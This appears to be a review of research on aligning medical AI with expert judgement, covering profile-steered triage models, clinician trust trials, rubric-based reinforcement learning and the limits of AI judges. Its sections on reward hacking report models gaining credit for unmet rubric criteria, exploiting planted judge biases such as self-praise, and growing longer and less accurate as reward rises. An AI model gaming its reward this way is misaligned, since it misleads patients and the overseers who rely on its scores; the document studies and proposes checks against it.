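Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, built an early test with 62 triage scenarios and six attributes of the decision-maker:

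- protocol focus, or keeping to the rules even when an exception seems sensible;
- fairness, or treating people alike whatever their identity or past actions;
- risk aversion, or preferring a more predictable outcome;
- continuing care, or staying with current patients instead of switching to new ones;
- moral desert, or favouring patients who have behaved well;
- utilitarianism, or trying to do the most good for the group.

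In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has worse injuries than a bystander who tried to stop the theft. The model chose to treat the thief first when it had no profile, but chose the bystander when given a profile high in moral desert.

Hu and colleagues described the desired attribute in the model's instructions. They also had the model make each decision ten times, five times with instructions to be high in the attribute and five times with instructions to be low in it. If the target was high, each choice under the high instructions counted as a vote for that option, and each choice under the low instructions counted as a vote against it. An option chosen four times under the high instructions and once under the low ones would score 3.

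Without a profile, Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, chose the option that matched the target about half the time. The instructions raised this to 76–80%, and the voting raised it to 83–86%. Another model, Falcon 7B, barely improved. The researchers deliberately made it obvious which option matched each attribute, so the test measured how well the models followed a profile more than how well they handled difficult triage.

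Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, separated the scoring from the choice. A language model scores every option on each attribute, and a formula selects the option closest to the profile:

distance = √((score₁ − target₁)² + (score₂ − target₂)² + …)

Suppose the profile is 0.8 for moral desert and 0.2 for favouring one's own unit. Treating the bystander first scores 0.9 and 0.3, a distance of 0.14 from the profile. Treating the thief first scores 0.1 and 0.3, a distance of 0.71, so the bystander comes first. The developer can reuse the scores when the profile changes.

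On general questions outside medicine, the method's best accuracy was 58.9% for moral choices and 68.4% for preferences about answer style and quality. Ordinary reward models were about as accurate as random choice when averaged over many profiles, because they score the same answer highest regardless of the profile.

### Whether medics trust a like-minded system

Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, at first represented each person's position on an attribute as a single number. The scores for how well an AI system matched a person then bunched between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for systems designed to match perfectly. The team switched to probability distributions, which spread the scores out. A distribution can distinguish a medic who alternates between two extremes from one who always takes a middle course, even though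 both have the same average.

In the first full trial, with 32 medics, nurses and other clinicians, a closer match did not predict greater trust. When the team clarified the scenarios and tried again, a closer match predicted trust for one attribute, saving the most lives, but not for the other, patients' future quality of life. After the team changed how it measured the attributes and reanalysed the data, a closer match predicted trust for both. Because the researchers chose the new method after seeing the first results, this is weaker evidence than a fresh trial would provide.

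In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues describe a later experiment with 64 military medical staff. The correlation between how closely a system matched a participant's profile and how much the participant trusted it was 0.22 to 0.23, so the match accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose between a matched system and an unmatched one, they delegated to the matched system 85% of the time.

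These experiments measured trust, and medics may trust a system that makes the same mistakes they do. None of the results shows that patients would do better. British and American researchers ran similar trials in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an account by the UK defence laboratory Dstl, says the findings will inform further research but gives no results.

DARPA has since extended the programme to cybersecurity. It aims to raise the share of decisions people delegate from 60% to 85%, according to *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) by Kitware, one of its contractors.

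### Who chooses the profile

In these trials, the profile came from the medic who would delegate the decision. That suited a study of trust, but patients also have an interest in how a medic ranks them. Cohn and colleagues warn that a system matched to someone who strongly values quality of life could give low priority to patients with severe disabilities. They want official medical standards to limit how far a profile can change decisions.

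Some attributes should probably not be open to choice. One attribute in the later trials was how strongly a medic favours patients from their own unit, but the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment.

A hospital could set the permitted range, because it is responsible for the care and patients can complain to it. Clinicians could then choose within that range, and patients could decide matters that mainly affect themselves, such as how much they want to know about their chances of survival. For a crisis line, Jafari and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experts whose approach suits the service.

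No hospital sets the profile for a general chatbot, and the chatbot often can't tell whether a user is curious or in danger. Its developer therefore chooses the profile for everyone, even if only by averaging experts' labels. Jafari and colleagues want developers to disclose which experts' perspectives shaped a system. They add that patients, carers and community health workers may judge its answers by different standards from psychiatrists.

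## Whether richer feedback produces better answers

Detailed expert feedback is worth its cost only if models trained on it give better advice. To test this, researchers would train two models that differed only in the format of the feedback, such as plain preferences for one and written criteria for the other, and give both models cases kept out of training. Clinicians could then compare the answers without knowing which model wrote each one, though tracking patients' outcomes would be better.

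Each of the main medical experiments meets part of this standard. The table lists the best-controlled comparisons first, because even excellent clinicians can't tell what caused an improvement if several things changed at once.

| Study | Difference between the models | How researchers assessed the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One score for all the reasoning, or a score for each step | Accuracy on medical tests |
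| Rezaei and colleagues | Rubric used as a number, or as text for a teacher model | Judge with rubrics |
| *Quark Medical Alignment* | How the attribute weights changed during training | Blinded senior physicians |
| Lyu and colleagues | Rubrics drafted by a model, or revised by physicians | Automated benchmarks |
| Nagar and colleagues | A small trained model, or GPT-5 | Blinded physicians |
| *ResidencyRL* | Training, or no training | Blinded clinicians |

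Zhang and colleagues found a clear benefit from scoring each step, while Rezaei and colleagues found almost none from keeping the rubric as text. The studies with blinded clinicians either kept the feedback format the same or changed much else along with it.

None of these studies followed patients, although trials that do so are possible. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a randomised trial of nearly 10,000 patient encounters at 16 Kenyan clinics. Half the clinical officers had GPT-4o checking their notes in the background, and the other half worked without it. A trial of feedback formats would instead give both groups the tool and vary only how developers had trained it.

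### Practice on simulated patients

The most favourable verdict from clinicians comes from *ResidencyRL*, published in August 2026. Google researchers trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 invented cases. In each one, the model questioned a simulated patient, then submitted a diagnosis, a management plan and a clinical note. Judges scored the consultation on 26 scales in six groups, and a formula combined the scores:

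reward = 3 × (3/9 management + 2/9 diagnosis + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 style) − penalties

Each group's score runs from 0 to 1, so a perfect consultation scores 3 points. In the cases designed to test safety, missing a red flag (a sign of possible serious illness) subtracts 3 points, so good documentation can't make up for it. Inventing part of the patient's history subtracts only 2, so an otherwise perfect consultation with one invention scores 1, more than an honest but mediocre one that scores 0.9. Total penalties are capped at 3, so a second serious failure might not lower the score any further.

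In one case, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips. She says she takes "a blood pressure pill" but names it only if the model asks directly. The pill is lisinopril, which caused the swelling. The judges can see this, so they can reward the model for asking. That avoids the problem in the earlier headache example, where doctors who already had the patient's record gave little credit for questions.

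The researchers tested the model on 200 new cases in which simulated patients played down symptoms, withheld information or resisted advice:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Good diagnosis (at least 4 out of 5) | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Missed a red flag | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Did something contraindicated | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Underestimated the urgency | 4.0% | 4.5% |

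Missed red flags fell by 31% in relative terms, but the trained model still missed a red flag in almost a third of these cases. The same automated scoring system supplied both the reward and the test results, and the researchers accept that these figures mainly show the model learned to raise its reward.

The better evidence comes from 97 cases written by clinicians. Board-certified physicians read consultations by the trained and untrained models without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model overall in 87.6% of cases and the untrained one in 10.3%. The trained model's lead was largest for gathering information, where physicians preferred it in 90.7% of cases. On the safety of the management plan, they preferred it in 42.3% of cases and called 54.6% a tie.

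An automated judge favoured the trained model even in cases where physicians did not. The model's median lead on a five-point scale was 0.31 points in those cases and 0.61 where physicians preferred it. The judge's scores reflected real differences but exaggerated the improvement. On two sets of cases from AgentClinic, an outside test of diagnosis, the trained model's accuracy rose by 4.2 and 6.5 points, but chance could explain either gain.

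These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the format of the feedback, because the researchers didn't train a version on a single overall rating. The trained model had practised on thousands of consultations and the untrained one had not, so a reward based on one overall rating might have produced much of the same improvement. The researchers did test one alternative to training, showing the untrained model five of the best consultations from training. This raised its management score from 0.825 to 0.843, compared with 0.927 for the trained model, so practice with a reward improved the score more than examples did.

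The result is also awkward for critics of scalar rewards. The model learned from one number per consultation, and clinicians still strongly preferred it.

### Higher rubric scores and less accurate answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that training on detailed criteria can make answers worse. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward came from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the answers. On medical criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority 82.9% of the time and the stronger judge 92.1%.

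They looked for two separate problems. The judge might give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric itself might leave out something important. To measure the judge's mistakes, they took the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

If a model gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%. On medical questions, the rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

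Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. Suppose a criterion for the man with the tight jaw requires the answer to tell him to call an ambulance and not to drive. A judge might give credit when the answer includes only one of the two instructions, infer an instruction the answer never states, or accept "seek medical advice" as close enough. Each kind of mistake accounted for roughly a third of the wrong credits.

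The weak judge's mistakes also affected results on HealthBench, which supplied none of the training questions. The medical model's score peaked at step 200 of training and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. With the stronger judge, the HealthBench score rose until training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They let the model write answers while looking at the rubric, then calculated how probable those answers would be if it could not see the rubric:

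gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

A gap near zero means the model already answers much as it would if it were given the rubric. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. A developer could use this signal to stop training early.

The second problem persisted after training with a stronger judge. Panel members who had the medical rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubrics the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

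The likely explanation is that rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that an answer could meet by containing a fact, a disclaimer or some formatting. Only 8.6% went to being correct or avoiding faults. A doctor can list what a good answer about chest pain should mention, but not every false or distracting statement a model might add. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and fault-avoidance criteria they met fell slightly. Answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims.

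This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether more negative criteria would prevent the decline. They checked the panel against human graders on individual criteria, which doesn't show that clinicians would share its overall preferences. They also trained each version only once, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal with different models and judges, so the reversal is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

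Like the Google study, these experiments compare rubric training with no training. They show that detailed criteria can make answers worse, but not whether a reward based on overall ratings would have done more or less damage. The two studies also differ in too many ways for us to know why their results were opposite. Google started from a much stronger model, showed its judges the correct diagnosis and used scales for quality instead of long lists of content.

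### Judges with planted biases

It is usually hard to tell which of a judge's habits a model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias to the reward:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. If the feature is self-praise, an answer that scores 0.5 and includes self-praise earns 1.0, more than an answer that scores 0.9 without it. The other features were particular words, phrases of blessing and a fixed format. Wang and colleagues tested each of the four features on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks, running eight experiments with the small model Qwen3-4B.

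The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight cases. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without an added bias raised the score to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Training with the bonus for particular words or the one for blessings still raised the score, but only to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively.

Models began exploiting a bias sooner when the rewarded feature often appeared in good answers. On the instruction-following tasks, the odds of the favoured words appearing were 1.09 times as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the model began to exploit them around step 116. For self-praise, the odds ratio was 0.53, and exploitation began around step 478. In medicine, careful answers often include a long list of possible causes, so a judge's bias toward long lists might be one of the first a model exploits.

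The bonus was large and artificial, so the experiments don't show how often real judges cause this much harm. They also aren't evidence against rubrics in particular, since a judge that gives one overall rating can have the same biases.

### What judges fail to notice

LLM judges can overlook a missing warning, even a vital one, because the answer contains no wrong sentence to find. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight judge designs on 495 pairs of clinical notes. One note in each pair was sound and the other had a single error. Guessing would give the flawed note the lower score in 50% of pairs. The judges did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

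Rewording the instructions and taking votes among judges did not make omissions reliably detectable. Breaking the search into a series of simple checks helped. The judge first listed the facts in the transcript of the consultation, then looked for each one in the note. This procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of sound notes. A single prompt that combined the steps flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound ones.

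This is an argument for written criteria over overall ratings. With a criterion such as "tells him to call an ambulance", a judge can check for a specific omission. Written criteria help only with omissions that someone anticipated, and even then judges may give credit for missing content, as they did in the *MetaRubric* experiment.

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to judge whether medical advice was complete, using broad scales, detailed scales and question-specific checklists. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, excluding one circular comparison in which the same checklists defined the correct verdicts. Clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers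 to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

With more detailed scales, the judges marked more answers as incomplete but were no better at picking out the right ones. The strongest judge was GPT-5 Mini, so newer models may do better. For the HealthBench questions, the supposedly correct verdicts also came from a language model applying the physicians' criteria.

### The same verdict for different reasons

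Judges and clinicians can also agree that an answer is incomplete but disagree about what is missing. DeLucia and colleagues found that when both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one example, a clinician wanted a warning to avoid weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge wanted warnings about complications such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy.

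If that judge supplied the reward, the model would learn to add the judge's warnings and might never learn the clinician's. A developer who checked only how often the judge and the clinician reached the same verdict would miss the problem. Recording the reasons for each verdict would reveal it, so richer feedback has a practical use even if the final reward is still one number.

A judge can also agree with clinicians on most answers and still miss the dangerous ones when unsafe answers are rare. Abou Mrad and colleagues illustrate this with two invented sets of 100 notes. In both, the judge passes five unsafe notes and rejects five safe ones, so it agrees with clinicians 90% of the time. In the first set, 50 notes are unsafe and the judge catches 45 of them. In the second, only five are unsafe and it catches none. They also cite a real evaluation of a paediatric system, in which judges giving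 pass-or-fail verdicts passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe.

*Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compared five LLM judges with six expert clinicians on questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The best judges matched the experts on only 4 of 11 criteria. Some judges were consistently too harsh and others too lenient. The judges also did worse in Kinyarwanda and missed demographic biases that local doctors noticed. Rewards based on their scores could therefore teach a model to neglect problems that matter to the people it serves, however many criteria the rubric contains.

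### Wrong labels as a rival explanation

Poor advice may result more from wrong labels than from the labels' format. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wrong labels using MedCalc-Bench, a set of questions that require a model to calculate medical risk scores, such as the risk of bleeding, from a patient's history. GPT-4 had helped to produce the original answers, and Ye and colleagues estimate that at least 27% of the test set's answers were wrong or impossible to calculate.

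Five copies of a newer model recalculated each answer without seeing the original, and a result became the new label if at least four copies agreed on it. Physicians then worked out 50 of the answers themselves. The new labels matched the physicians' answers 74% of the time, and the original labels matched 20% of the time. These 50 were cases where the new and original labels disagreed strongly, so neither figure describes the benchmark as a whole.

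Ye and colleagues then trained one model on the old labels and another on the new ones, keeping everything else the same. On questions that physicians had labelled, the model trained on the new labels was 13.5 percentage points more accurate (95% confidence interval 10.6 to 16.6). The format of the reward did not change, so correcting labels can produce a large improvement without richer feedback.

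For comparison, Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy by 4.4 to 6.3 points by scoring each reasoning step instead of giving the reasoning one score. The tasks and models were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that label errors generally matter more. A risk score also has one right answer, whereas doctors can defend several ways of advising a worried patient.

The effects of detail and accuracy overlap, because detailed records make errors easier to find. In an initial audit, Ye and colleagues gave a model the patient facts and calculation rules behind each original label, so it could check where the label had gone wrong. A plain preference label comes without such facts or rules. To separate the two effects, researchers could train four models, one for each combination of plain or detailed feedback and rushed or checked expert work. If checking helped equally in both formats and detail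 added nothing, improving accuracy would be more worthwhile than adding detail.

### Testing what a judge has changed

Abou Mrad and colleagues, in a perspective article led from Johns Hopkins University, argue that a judge becomes part of the intervention once its scores are used to choose a prompt or train a model. Suppose an AI system that writes clinical notes omits an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's rubric doesn't cover follow-up instructions, the note can pass. Training the system on that verdict could then make the omission more common while the judge gives the system's notes higher scores.

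The same risk exists when developers merely try several prompts and keep the one with the best score. In one study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to the AI judge, but it also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. A judge from another model family measured a safety gain of only 13.1 points.

They therefore want developers to compare the changed system with the version it would replace, on sealed cases not used in development. The assessors should be independent and not know which system produced each answer or how the judge scored it. Developers should decide in advance what result would be good enough. Once they use the results to revise the system, those cases are no longer an independent test.

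Abou Mrad and colleagues propose a further comparison for companies that say a judge's labels can replace clinicians'. Developers would train one model on clinicians' labels and another on the judge's, with the same starting point, cases, number of labels, training method and computing power. If the judge-trained model performed worse, the gap would have to stay within a margin set on clinical grounds. The nearest existing study, by Lyu and colleagues, compared drafted and revised rubrics only on benchmarks.

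Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose both models really miss 5% of emergencies, and clinicians would accept a difference of at most 2 percentage points. With separate cases for each model, researchers would need about 1,900 emergencies per model for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger difference. Testing both models on the same cases could reduce that number, but the 97 cases in the Google comparison would be far too few. Abou Mrad and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals still need feasibility testing.

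Their comparison would show whether clinicians need to supply the labels, but not which format clinicians should use. To test the format, researchers could keep the clinicians and their total hours the same and vary only the feedback task. At Lyu and colleagues' pace of 5.4 minutes per question, clinicians could review about 1,100 rubrics in 100 hours. If choosing between two answers took half as long, they could cover twice as many questions in the same time. Blinded assessors could then judge whether the extra questions made up for the missing reasons.
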